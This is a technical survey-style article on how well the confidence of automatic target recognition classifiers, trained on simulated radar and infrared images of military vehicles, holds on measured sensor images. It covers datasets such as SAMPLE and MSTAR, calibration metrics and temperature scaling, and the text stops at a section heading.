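# Confidence of target classifiers trained on simulated sensor images and used on measured ones

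## Simulated target images and what a classifier's confidence means

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software assigns a vehicle type, such as a T-72 tank or a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, to an image from a radar, infrared or visible-light sensor. Modern versions are mostly neural networks that learn from labelled examples. The network outputs a type and a confidence, which is the probability, between 0 and 1, that it assigns to that type. An analyst who sees "T-72, 0.95" will want to read this as meaning that about 95 in 100 such calls are right. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories argued in 2003, in *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, that a target call is most useful with an estimate of its reliability, and that the field had generally ignored this.

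Classifiers for military vehicles are often trained on simulated images, which makes their confidence harder to trust. Simulated images are calculated by a computer from a 3D model of the vehicle and a physical model of the sensor, while measured images come from a real sensor. Many papers call them "synthetic" and "real".

### Why measured images are scarce

Much of the public research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which forms an image from echoes collected along a flight path. SAR works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles show up strongly in it, but it needs an aircraft. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, a paper on a dataset that pairs simulated and measured images, suggests that the cost of flying is the most likely reason the standard public collection was already over 20 years old when the paper was written.

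Flying more often would not close the gap, because a vehicle's radar signature changes with the viewing angle, the radar's frequency and bandwidth, the ground underneath, the position of the turret and doors, and whether the fuel tanks are on. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* that nobody can measure all the combinations. They build simulators and so have an interest in that conclusion, but the number of images required supports it. Covering ten vehicles from three heights and at every half degree of the compass takes 21,600 images, and repeating this on 30 different ground surfaces takes 648,000. The usual training set of measured images has 3,671.

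Kim, Jang and colleagues (2024) say in *Soft Segmented Randomization* that it is nearly impossible to collect radar images of specific foreign tanks or aircraft directly, whereas an engineer can build a 3D model of one from drawings, photographs and video clips. Radar images are also hard to read, so labelling them usually takes an expert, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. Their survey also lists a much larger measured collection, ATRNet-STAR, with 194,324 airborne radar images of 40 vehicle types. This eases the shortage for general research but does little for someone who needs images from a particular radar of a vehicle that is not among the 40.

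Infrared images are scarce for similar reasons. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, cite cost and operational restrictions, and the restrictions are not limited to drones. The US Army has released a database of more than 600,000 visible and infrared images that includes military vehicles, but only researchers in NATO countries can get it, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues, 2024). The database also has less variety than its size suggests, because its vehicle images are video frames and neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

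### How a computer makes a radar image

Simulation starts with a 3D model made of small flat facets. Each facet gets a material, which determines how strongly it reflects radar waves. The quality of this input varies a great deal. Camus and his co-authors downloaded one ready-made model per vehicle and gave the facets generic materials. The makers of SAMPLE moved the hatches and doors on their models to match photographs of the actual vehicles, because at a wavelength of about 3 cm even a small hatch affects the echo.

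Next, the simulator traces the echoes, commonly with a method called shooting and bouncing rays. It sends a dense bundle of rays from the radar towards the model and follows each one as it reflects from facet to facet. The paths follow geometrical optics, the ordinary rule of mirror reflection. At the last facet, the simulator uses physical optics, an approximation that treats the lit surface as a source of new waves, to calculate the strength and phase of the field that returns to the antenna. Multiple bounces matter because two plates at a right angle, or a hull side and the ground, send a strong echo straight back. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) followed rays through up to five bounces in their comparison of two simulators, *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*. Programs that solve the full wave equations are more exact, but they are far too slow to generate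 a training set.

The simulation adds up the returning waves for each pulse and frequency to produce a signal record equivalent to what a real radar stores during its flight. A public example is the *T-72 SAR data dome*, a set of such records for one tank, simulated with no ground beneath it. The set has a separate file for each combination of azimuth (compass direction) and elevation (height angle).

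The last step is image formation, which turns the simulated echoes into an image the same way a real radar does. The processor calculates distance from the timing of the echoes, and position along the flight path from how their phase changes as the antenna moves. If the pixel spacing, resolution and processing match those of the real sensor, any remaining differences between simulated and measured images should come from the vehicle model, the scene and the wave physics.

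Many training sets are made without simulating the signal record. The simulator traces rays for one antenna position, in the middle of the flight path, and draws the echoes on a grid as perfectly sharp points. It then blurs this ideal image and adds noise to imitate the sensor. This method leaves out effects that build up along the flight path, such as parts of the vehicle gradually passing into shadow, but it is very fast. Camus and colleagues made their 21,600 images in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

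Two simulators can also produce different images of the same vehicle. The 2025 comparison tested Salsa, which traces rays, and MOCEM, which searches the mesh for a short list of shapes known to dominate radar echoes, such as flat plates and two- or three-sided corners. Given the same 3D model of a BMP-2, each program came closer to the measured image in some parts of the vehicle and missed in others. A classifier trained on one program's images therefore learns the vehicle as that program renders it.

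### The infrared equivalent

An infrared camera records mainly the heat that surfaces give off, so the simulator must first predict their temperatures. It again starts from a mesh, now with material properties such as heat capacity, conductivity and emissivity (how readily a surface radiates). For each patch of surface, it balances the heat coming from the engine, the sun and the surroundings against the heat lost to the air and the sky. It repeats this calculation through the day, because a tank that stood in the sun at noon is still warm in the evening. Wind can cause errors in these temperatures. Packard, Datema and colleagues (2025), in *Improving MuSES EO/IR target and background scene simulation accuracy*, tested their company's software on barrels behind a wall and found that assuming the same wind everywhere made the simulated barrels too cold. From temperature and emissivity, the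 program computes the radiation that leaves each surface, reduces it for absorption and scattering in the atmosphere, and adds the blur of the lens and the noise of the detector. The term "synthetic infrared images" also covers images made by much rougher methods. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, set the brightness of each part by hand in a game engine until the vehicles looked roughly like the measured ones, and used only night scenes to avoid modelling sunlight. Visible-light simulation is closer to ordinary computer graphics because it models reflected light instead of heat.

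### SAMPLE, MSTAR and SAMPLE+

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, the Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment, in 2019. The public part holds 1,345 pairs of radar images, each with one measured and one simulated image of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. The ten types are a mixture of tanks, troop carriers, guns and trucks, namely the 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70, M1, M2, M35, M60, M548, T-72 and ZSU-23-4. Azimuth runs from 10 to 80 degrees and elevation from 14 to 17. The usual split uses the 806 pairs at 14 to 16 degrees elevation for training and the 539 pairs at 17 degrees for testing. Because the pose is the same within a pair, a drop in confidence or accuracy from the simulated image to the measured one suggests a flaw in the simulation.

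SAMPLE's measured half comes from MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the same laboratory and the US defence research agency DARPA collected in the 1990s. MSTAR has no simulated images, covers nearly all azimuths, and includes three variants each of the BMP-2 and the T-72. Its standard ten-type test shares only five types with SAMPLE, but both use images from the same measurement campaign, so good results on the two are not independent confirmations.

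SAMPLE is also an easy test. Camus and colleagues point out that its angles leave out the direct front, side and rear views, which may be the hardest, and that no military user will have 3D models matched so closely to the exact vehicles in the test. If a classifier's confidence is unreliable on SAMPLE, it will probably be unreliable in the field too, but confidence that is reliable on SAMPLE may not be reliable in the field.

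Every vehicle in SAMPLE belongs to one of the ten types, so the dataset cannot show how a classifier handles other vehicles. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) covers that case by adding the rest of the public MSTAR images. *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection* (Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio, 2025) uses a similarly extended set called SAMPLE+. The classifier has to recognise ten of the types, and the others are confusers, vehicles outside that set. Its training data includes three of the confuser types, labelled only as "unknown", and the rest appear only in the test.

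### From scores to confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per vehicle type. The scores can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score for type $k$, and the sum runs over all types. Suppose a network that classifies three types gives scores of 4 to the T-72, 2 to the BMP-2 and 1 to the BTR-70. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their total gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network classifies the target as a T-72 with a confidence of 0.84.

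The probabilities from this formula add up to 1 whatever the image shows, so even for a farm tractor, the full probability is divided among the three types. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, which training tends to widen on the training images. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that 0.84 means "right 84 times in 100". Testing that requires counting how often the classifier is right when it gives a probability of about 0.84.

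Calibration is the agreement between a classifier's confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. A perfectly calibrated classifier correctly names 80% of the images to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The word also refers to adjusting confidence to reach this agreement and, in a separate sense, to the calibration of radar and infrared sensors. Calibration is always relative to a population of images, so the same network can be well calibrated on simulated images and badly calibrated on measured ones.

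A reliability diagram shows how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. Each point represents a group of predictions with similar confidence, with the group's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal are well calibrated. Points below it show overconfidence, since the classifier is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it show underconfidence. Printing the number of images beside each point is helpful because the share of correct answers among only three images, for example, can vary widely by chance.

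### Measuring the gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is its share of correct answers and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ its average confidence. Take ten invented predictions:

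| Confidences in the group | Correct | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.58 | 1 of 2 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.73, 0.74, 0.78 | 2 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.025 |
| 0.92, 0.95, 0.96, 0.98, 0.99 | 3 of 5 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.180 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.215. Most of it comes from the five predictions above 0.9, which an analyst would be most inclined to act on.

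An ECE means little without the number of images and the grouping used to calculate it. If the classifier had been right on both images in the top row, its accuracy would have risen from 60% to 70%, but the ECE would also have risen, to 0.295, because two correct answers at a confidence of 0.55 count as underconfidence. Putting the same ten predictions into a single group lowers the ECE to 0.115, because overconfidence and underconfidence then cancel.

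A useless classifier can also score well. With ten equally common vehicle types, a network that gives each about 0.1 will be right about one time in ten, and its ECE will be close to zero. Two other measures catch this, because they look at the probability of the true type on each image. The Brier score is the squared error of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\,(p_{ik} - y_{ik})^2$$

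In this formula $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to type $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the true type and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, although some papers use versions with a different range. Log loss takes the logarithm of the probability given to the true type, $t_i$:

$$\mathrm{Log\ loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln p_{i,t_i}$$

The network that gives 0.1 to every type gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a log loss of 2.30, both poor. The two measures differ in how they penalize confident mistakes. A classifier that puts 0.99 on the wrong type and 0.01 on the right one gets a Brier score of 1.96 for that image, near the maximum, and a log loss of 4.6. Log loss has no maximum, so a handful of such images can dominate the average. Both measures also improve when the classifier gets more answers right, so a better score alone does not prove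 better calibration.

### Adjusting the confidence

Three standard methods correct confidence after training without changing the network. All of them need a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training.

Temperature scaling divides every raw score by one number, $T$, before the softmax. $T$ is usually fitted by minimizing log loss on the calibration set. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. With $T = 2$, the scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in the T-72 drops from 0.84 to 0.63. Dividing all scores by the same positive number keeps their order, so temperature scaling never changes the predicted class. Because it fits only one number, it can use a small calibration set, but it cannot lower confidence for T-72s while raising it for trucks.

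Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for classifiers with two classes, passes a score $s$ through an S-shaped curve with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a s + b)}}$$

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It fits the step function that is closest to the observed results without ever decreasing. In the table's three groups, accuracy falls from 0.67 in the middle group to 0.60 in the top one, so isotonic regression would merge those two groups and give all eight predictions 5/8, or 0.625. With plenty of data, this flexibility lets it correct errors that don't follow a simple curve, but with little data it mostly fits the noise in the calibration set.

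Platt scaling and isotonic regression can both change the predicted class. With two classes, the adjustment can move a probability across 0.5. With more than two, engineers usually fit a separate curve for each class and then rescale the results to add up to 1. If a network gives 0.50 to the T-72 and 0.45 to the BMP-2, but tends to overrate T-72s on the calibration set, the curves might change these values to 0.40 and 0.48, making BMP-2 the predicted class. To keep predictions unchanged, an engineer can instead fit a single curve to the confidence of whichever class the network chose.

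Each method assumes that the calibration set resembles the images the classifier will meet in use. That assumption is doubtful when the training images are simulated, because the obvious calibration set is another batch from the same simulator. For example, if a network classifies 98% of simulated images correctly but 70% of measured ones, a temperature fitted on simulated images will tend to bring its average confidence on those images close to 0.98. The fit provides no information about the 70% accuracy on measured images.

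Public radar studies rarely test directly whether a calibration fitted on simulated images still holds on measured ones. They also rarely test whether measured images can restore a calibration that fails, how many images that takes, or whether those images need labels. Flynn and colleagues, for example, judge their classifiers by accuracy and by how well they separate known vehicles from confusers, and either measure can be high while the confidence values are wrong. Much of the direct evidence on calibration comes from civilian tests that go from simulated images to real ones, and how far it applies to tanks on radar is partly a matter of judgement.

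## How simulation errors make confidence wrong

A simulation error makes confidence wrong when it lowers a classifier's accuracy on measured images but leaves its confidence high. Simulation errors tend to do this because they are systematic. If the 3D model of a T-62 tank has a part in the wrong place, every simulated T-62 shows the resulting echo, and the network learns to associate that echo with the T-62. It may then confidently misclassify a measured T-72 with a similar echo as a T-62. An error that only removes a feature is usually less harmful, because the class scores tend to move closer together and confidence falls along with accuracy.

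The radar tests in this section show how much each kind of simulation error lowers classifiers' accuracy on military vehicles. The evidence for how these errors affect confidence is mostly mathematical, with some support from tests on civilian images.

### Errors in radar images

In a measured radar image, the ground around a vehicle appears as a grainy texture called clutter, with bushes, tracks and patches of different brightness. Simulators often leave the clutter out or fill the area with random noise of uniform strength, since nobody knows in advance what ground a target will stand on. An error in the ground's brightness alone can greatly reduce accuracy. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, trained a plain network on images from the MOCEM simulator and tested it on measured MSTAR images. The network classified 43% of the images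 correctly when the simulated ground was about as bright as MSTAR's, but only 26% when it was 5 decibels darker, or about a third of the power.

Confidence can be wrong partly because networks use the background to tell vehicles apart whenever they can. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Shaya also trained a network on two plain scenes from the newer ATRNet-STAR collection. It scored 97% on held-out images from those scenes but 23% on three cluttered ones, and removing the background raised accuracy on the cluttered scenes to 31%. All these images are measured, not simulated, but the results show that accuracy on held-out images from the training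 scenes can be a poor predictor of accuracy elsewhere. Held-out simulated images have the same weakness.

Errors in the 3D model show up in the simulated image as missing, extra or misplaced bright points. Camus and his co-authors compared their downloaded models with photographs of the MSTAR vehicles and found many such errors. The rear spoilers of the BTR-60 were too high, which produced a corner echo that the measured images lack. The blade of the D7 bulldozer hung in the air instead of lying on the ground. The ZIL-131 truck was 40 cm too long and had no rear bumper or front winch, and the simulator treated a log on the back of the ZSU-23-4 as metal. These errors are a poor predictor of which vehicles a classifier will get wrong, though. The D7 reached 82% accuracy with their best method, while the BRDM-2, which isn't among the vehicles listed with errors, had the lowest accuracy at 48%.

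A simulator with perfect physics would still cause errors if its 3D model showed the wrong variant of a vehicle. The same paper tested the effect of variants using only measured images. A network trained on one variant of the T-72 recognised that variant 93% of the time and the other two variants 72% of the time. For the BMP-2, accuracy fell from 80% to 68%. The test covered only two vehicle types, but the losses come purely from differences between vehicles with the same name. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* (Senczyszyn, Helman and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in the 3D model in a more controlled way, by moving the corners of a mesh at random before simulating its radar images. The target was SLICY, a test object built from simple reflectors, which makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of a tank.

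Approximating the echoes adds its own errors. In a 2025 comparison of the simulators MOCEM and Salsa, Camus and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each program's images of the same 3D models. Accuracy on measured images was 80.6% with MOCEM and 86.4% with Salsa.

Echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground are particularly difficult to simulate. Perfectly flat ground reflects a strong, sharply directed echo, like a mirror, while real soil scatters part of it. When Camus and colleagues varied only this part of the simulation in 2026, accuracy on measured images was 77.9% without these echoes and 79.4% with flat ground. With nine kinds of rough ground, it ranged from 82.3% to 86.4%, and soil moisture made little difference. Tracing too few rays also distorts the simulated vehicle. One ray per square centimetre gave 85% accuracy, but one per 1,000 square centimetres gave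 42%, because the rays missed much of the vehicle's shape.

Finally, a measured vehicle may be a few pixels away from its position in the simulated images, because the radar captures only part of it, which makes it hard to centre. This small shift can make a network trained only on centred targets fail. In the 2022 tests, randomly shifting the training images by up to five pixels raised the plain network's accuracy from 24% to 43%.

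### Errors in infrared images

The simulator's heat balance depends on assumptions about the past few hours. If the simulated engine has run for an hour and the real one has just started, the simulated hot patches over the engine and exhaust are too bright. Small temperature errors matter, particularly at short wavelengths. By Planck's law, simulating a 300 kelvin (27 °C) surface as 5 degrees too warm overstates its emission by about 8% at a wavelength of 10 micrometres and about 22% at 4 micrometres. The error can even make a vehicle appear brighter than the grass when it should be darker.

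Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb part of this radiation, so if the simulated air is too dry or the distance too short, the vehicle stands out too clearly. Upadhyay and colleagues note that some atmospheric models also assume the air is the same in every horizontal direction, so they can't represent a local patch of mist.

Liiv and colleagues compared 20,000 simulated thermal images of drones with 3,000 real ones to measure errors in background contrast and sensor behaviour. The simulated backgrounds had too much fine detail, because real scenes fade towards an even grey as everything in them approaches the same temperature. The simulated drones had too little detail. Edge strength varied over four times as much within the real drones, which heat unevenly, as within the simulated ones. The largest pixel-level difference, 1.24 standard deviations, was in how jagged the distribution of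 brightness values was. The researchers link this to automatic gain control, a camera function that stretches the temperatures in each scene over the available brightness levels. Added noise reproduced the grain of real images quite well.

The simulated targets were civil-style quadcopters with an even artificial glow, placed in front of backgrounds from an image generator. A simulator based on heat physics should render the targets better, but gain control would still be a problem unless the simulator included it. The camera sets its gain from the whole scene, so a wrong background temperature changes the brightness of a vehicle even if the vehicle is otherwise rendered correctly.

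### SAMPLE without its advantages

The makers of SAMPLE fitted their 3D models to the actual vehicles and also shifted each measured image until its target lined up with the target in the matching simulated image. Nobody can align images this way in the field, because choosing the matching simulated image requires knowing the vehicle type, which is what the classifier is supposed to determine.

Camus and colleagues tested in 2022 how much the good results on SAMPLE owe to these advantages. They kept the simulated training images and changed only the measured test images. They went back to the unshifted originals and added MSTAR images of BMP-2 and T-72 variants that the 3D models don't match. They then tried ten training recipes that Inkawhich and colleagues had tested on the original SAMPLE in 2021. Five of them are shown here, with accuracy on measured images in percent:

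| Training recipe | Original test | Modified test | Modified test, random shifts in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.8 | 33.6 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial training | 76.8 | 39.7 | 47.8 |
| Label smoothing, noise and dropout | 91.1 | 47.9 | 54.8 |
| Mixup, noise and dropout | 90.3 | 49.2 | 47.9 |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.5 | 47.0 | 66.1 |

Adversarial training adds small disturbances chosen to mislead the network. Label smoothing sets the target probability slightly below 1, mixup blends pairs of images and their labels, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

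The best accuracy on the modified test was 66%, 23 points below the same recipe's accuracy on the original. This comparison understates the drop, because the 66% relied on random shifts that the original recipe didn't need. Without them, the recipe's accuracy fell by more than 42 points. The ranking also changed, as the recipe that scored highest on the original test, at 91%, reached only 55% on the modified one with shifts.

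Camus and his co-authors made both changes at once, so their figures don't show how much each contributed, although the large gain from random shifts suggests that alignment contributed a lot. They were also proposing a rival method, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in SAMPLE. But the changes are mild, since most of the 3D models still matched their vehicles and the images still covered only 70 degrees of azimuth.

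SAMPLE may therefore understate the gap between simulated and measured images. Suppose an engineer adjusts a classifier so that its average confidence on the original measured images is 0.90, in line with its accuracy. If its confidence stayed the same on the modified images, it would exceed its accuracy by 24 points. Confidence would probably drop somewhat, but Camus and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the size of the drop is unknown.

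### Three ways the images can change

Whether recalibration can help depends on what has changed between the simulator and the sensor. The probability of meeting an image $x$ with label $y$ is the product of two parts:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

The first factor gives how often each image occurs, and the second gives the probability of each vehicle type once the image is known.

**Covariate shift** is a change in $p(x)$ alone. For example, a simulator may produce equal numbers of images from every side of a vehicle, while most measured images show the front. This can worsen calibration even though the true probability of each class given an image stays the same. Suppose a classifier gives a confidence of 0.8 to front and side views alike, but is right on 60% of front views and 100% of side views. With equal numbers of each, its confidence matches its accuracy of 80%. If 90% of the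 measured images are front views and the rest are side views, its accuracy drops to 64% while its confidence stays at 0.8.

Covariate shift can also present the classifier with images unlike any it was trained on. Shaya trained networks on measured images taken from some elevation angles and tested them at others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Simulating more conditions can prevent some of these losses. Camus and colleagues tested classifiers on simulated images with a type of ground missing from the training images, and accuracy dropped by about 4 points on average. Training on all nine types of ground removed the loss.

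**A changed link between image and label** is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of each vehicle given the same image. A wrong 3D model can cause this. If the simulated T-72 lacks the real one's fuel barrel, an image of a tank with a barrel may be strong evidence for a T-62 in the simulated set but weak evidence in the measured set. The T-72 model in the 2022 study lacked the barrel. In the 2025 comparison, the classifier trained on images from both simulators misclassified 20% of measured T-72s as T-62s. Camus and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two tanks, and errors in the 3D models could make such confusions more common.

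**New classes** are vehicles that have no label in the training set, such as the confusers that Flynn and colleagues used.

Recalibration is best suited to covariate shift. If the simulated images cover everything the sensor will see, an engineer can weight each labelled simulated image according to how common such images are among the measured ones, then fit the calibration to the weighted images. This requires measured images, but they don't need labels.

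Correcting for a changed link requires labelled measured images, because only they show how often the classifier is right at a given score. Recalibration can then lower the classifier's confidence to match its true accuracy. Unlabelled images can't show which of the two problems is present, because both can make measured images look unfamiliar. The two problems usually occur together.

Recalibration can't correct a classifier's confidence on target types missing from its training data. A classifier trained on ten types always gives at least one of them a probability of 0.1 or more, however high the temperature, but all ten are wrong when the target is of an eleventh type.

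### Why one temperature cannot fit both sets

A small example shows what a changed link does to temperature scaling. Take a classifier that chooses between two vehicle types, and call the difference between its two scores the margin, $m$. The softmax formula then gives a confidence of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

Suppose every simulated image has a margin of 4 and the classifier gets 98% of them right. At $T = 1$ its confidence is also 0.98, so the confidence needs no correction. On measured images, the simulator's errors reduce the margin to 3. This lowers the confidence only to 0.95, but accuracy falls to 60%.

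*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which popularised temperature scaling for neural networks, gives a condition that the fitted $T$ must meet. Averaged over the calibration set, the score of the true class has to equal the score that the classifier's own probabilities predict. When all margins are the same, this simply means that confidence equals accuracy, $a$. Solving for $T$ gives:

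$$T = \frac{m}{\ln\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

The temperature that makes confidence match accuracy is $4 / \ln(0.98/0.02) = 1.03$ for the simulated images and $3 / \ln(0.60/0.40) = 7.4$ for the measured images. A temperature of 7.4 would cut the confidence on simulated images to 0.63, far below the classifier's 98% accuracy on them.

| $T$ | Confidence on simulated images (accuracy 0.98) | Confidence on measured images (accuracy 0.60) |
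|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9997 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 2.4 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 7.4 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

An engineer who fitted $T$ to a calibration set that is half simulated and half measured would get 2.4. This value makes confidence 14 points too low on simulated images and 18 points too high on measured ones. If the classifier will only ever see measured images, the engineer should fit $T$ to those and ignore the resulting error on simulated ones.

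A more flexible method such as isotonic regression could assign 0.98 to a margin of 4 and 0.60 to a margin of 3, but this works only because each source has a single margin in the example. Real margins vary from image to image, so a margin of 3.5 might come from either source and require a different confidence in each. The method would also need labelled measured images to learn the value of 0.60.

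Civilian tests have found the same problem with real networks. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) used 76 versions of a photograph collection, one clean and 75 corrupted in different ways and to different degrees. A single $T$ fitted to all versions together seemed well calibrated on the pooled images but left many individual versions miscalibrated, while a separate $T$ for each version worked well. The effect was larger on microscope images of cells from different experiments, where a single $T$ left one common network with an average ECE of about 10% per experiment. A method that predicts a suitable $T$ for each image reduced this to about 3%. None of these images are simulated, but the differences between the versions play the same role as the difference between a simulator and a sensor.

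### How perfect results on simulated images push T towards zero

As a classifier's accuracy on simulated images approaches 1, the logarithm in the denominator of the formula for $T$ grows without limit, so $T$ falls towards zero.

This doesn't depend on having two types or equal margins. For an image whose true type is $y$, the log loss is

$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)/T}\Bigr)$$

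If the classifier is right, $z_y$ is the highest score and every difference $z_y - z_k$ is positive. Lowering $T$ therefore shrinks every term in the sum. If the classifier is right on every image in the calibration set, a lower $T$ always reduces the total loss, so there is no best value above zero. As $T$ approaches zero, the confidence of every prediction approaches 1. A single misclassified image keeps the best $T$ above zero, because the loss on that image grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove both results.

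They consider too small a calibration set the realistic cause of perfect accuracy. Simulated images can also cause it, because the held-out images come from the same 3D models and simulator as the training images and may differ from them by only half a degree of azimuth. A classifier could get thousands of them right and still fail on measured images. Training may not reveal the problem either. When Camus and colleagues trained the published recipes on MOCEM images, every recipe converged well, but the best one reached only 54% accuracy on measured images.

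Near-perfect accuracy on simulated images is almost as bad. In the two-type example, one mistake in 1,000 simulated images with a margin of 4 gives $T = 0.58$. Calibration then worsens the overconfidence on the measured images, raising confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 although the classifier is still right only 60% of the time.

Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies: requiring $T$ to be at least 1, so that calibration never raises confidence, or adding a little smoothing to the fit, so that $T$ no longer goes to zero when accuracy is perfect. Both prevent further damage, but neither adds the missing information about measured images. With $T$ held at 1, confidence in the example stays at 0.95, which is still 35 points too high.

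### A lower bound on the calibration error

That gap of 35 points is also the smallest ECE the classifier can have on the measured images. In general, ECE is never smaller than the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. To prove this, divide the predictions into groups as before. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both weighted averages over the groups, so their difference is:

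$$\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b)$$

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. Therefore:

$$\bigl|\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \overline{\mathrm{acc}}\bigr| \;\le\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}_b - \mathrm{acc}_b\bigr| = \mathrm{ECE}$$

The two sides of the bound are equal if no group is overconfident while another is underconfident. The bound holds for any grouping, and *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) proves a version without groups.

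A classifier can be poorly calibrated even when its average confidence is close to its accuracy. At $T = 2.4$, the mixed set in the example has an average confidence of 0.81 and an accuracy of 0.79, but its ECE is 0.16 if the simulated and measured images fall into separate groups. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that grouping can hide calibration error but can't add to it, and gives an example in which two groups hide nearly all of an ECE of 0.5. These results concern the true error over a whole population. With few images, chance variation within the groups can also make the estimated ECE too large.

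The bound is useful for radar studies because most of them already report accuracy on measured images. If they also reported average confidence on the same images, readers could calculate a minimum ECE from the difference between the two.

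## How to test confidence on measured images

To test a classifier's confidence on measured images, an engineer needs labelled measured images that were not used to build it, and simulated images for comparison. The statistics are the same for every sensor. Radar studies show which ways of dividing the images give misleading results, but they seldom measure calibration, so some of the evidence on how many labels a test needs comes from studies of language models.

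### One classifier, two sets of images

The engineer first freezes the classifier, which means fixing the network's weights, the image processing and any temperature fitted on simulated images. The frozen classifier then scores two sets of images that it did not see in training, one simulated and one measured. For each set, the engineer reports accuracy, average confidence, a reliability diagram, the Brier score and log loss. A two-type classifier whose margin drops from 4 on simulated images to 3 on measured ones, as in the example of the previous section, would get these results:

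| | Simulated images | Measured images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Average confidence | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Brier score | 0.04 | 0.73 |
| Log loss | 0.10 | 1.25 |

The lower accuracy alone would make the last two rows worse. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and gives every image a confidence of 0.60 has a Brier score of 0.48 and a log loss of 0.67. The remaining 0.25 of the Brier score and 0.58 of the log loss come from overconfidence.

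The reliability diagram is necessary because average confidence can match accuracy even when the individual confidences are wrong.

All these figures describe one trained network. A claim about the training method needs several networks trained from different random starts. Shaya, for example, trained three for every result.

### What paired images add

The simulated and measured test sets may differ in more than their origin. If most measured images show the front of a vehicle while the simulated ones show every side, a drop in accuracy may come from the difference in viewing angles. The matched pairs in SAMPLE avoid this problem.

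Suppose a classifier is tested on 539 pairs of simulated and measured images. It gets both images right in 480 pairs, only the simulated one in 45, only the measured one in 5, and neither in 9. Its accuracy is 97% on the simulated images and 90% on the measured ones. The 45 pairs are the most informative, because in those the change from simulated to measured image made the classifier wrong. An average confidence of 0.5 in those 45 wrong answers would give an analyst some warning, while an average of 0.95 would give none.

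The simulated half of each pair has to stay out of training. *IRASNet* (2024), which proposes a network that suppresses clutter in radar images, divides SAMPLE in two ways. One follows the usual split by elevation, with simulated images for training and measured ones for the test. The other trains on simulated images at all elevations, 14 to 17 degrees, and tests on measured images at the same elevations. Training on all elevations is fair for finding accuracy on measured images, since a simulator can produce any angle in advance, but it leaves no unseen simulated images to compare with the measured ones. A classifier usually does very well on its own training images, so the gap between simulated and measured images would look too large.

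Where no pairs exist, the engineer can match each measured image with a held-out simulated image of the same type at the nearest angle.

### Splitting the measured images

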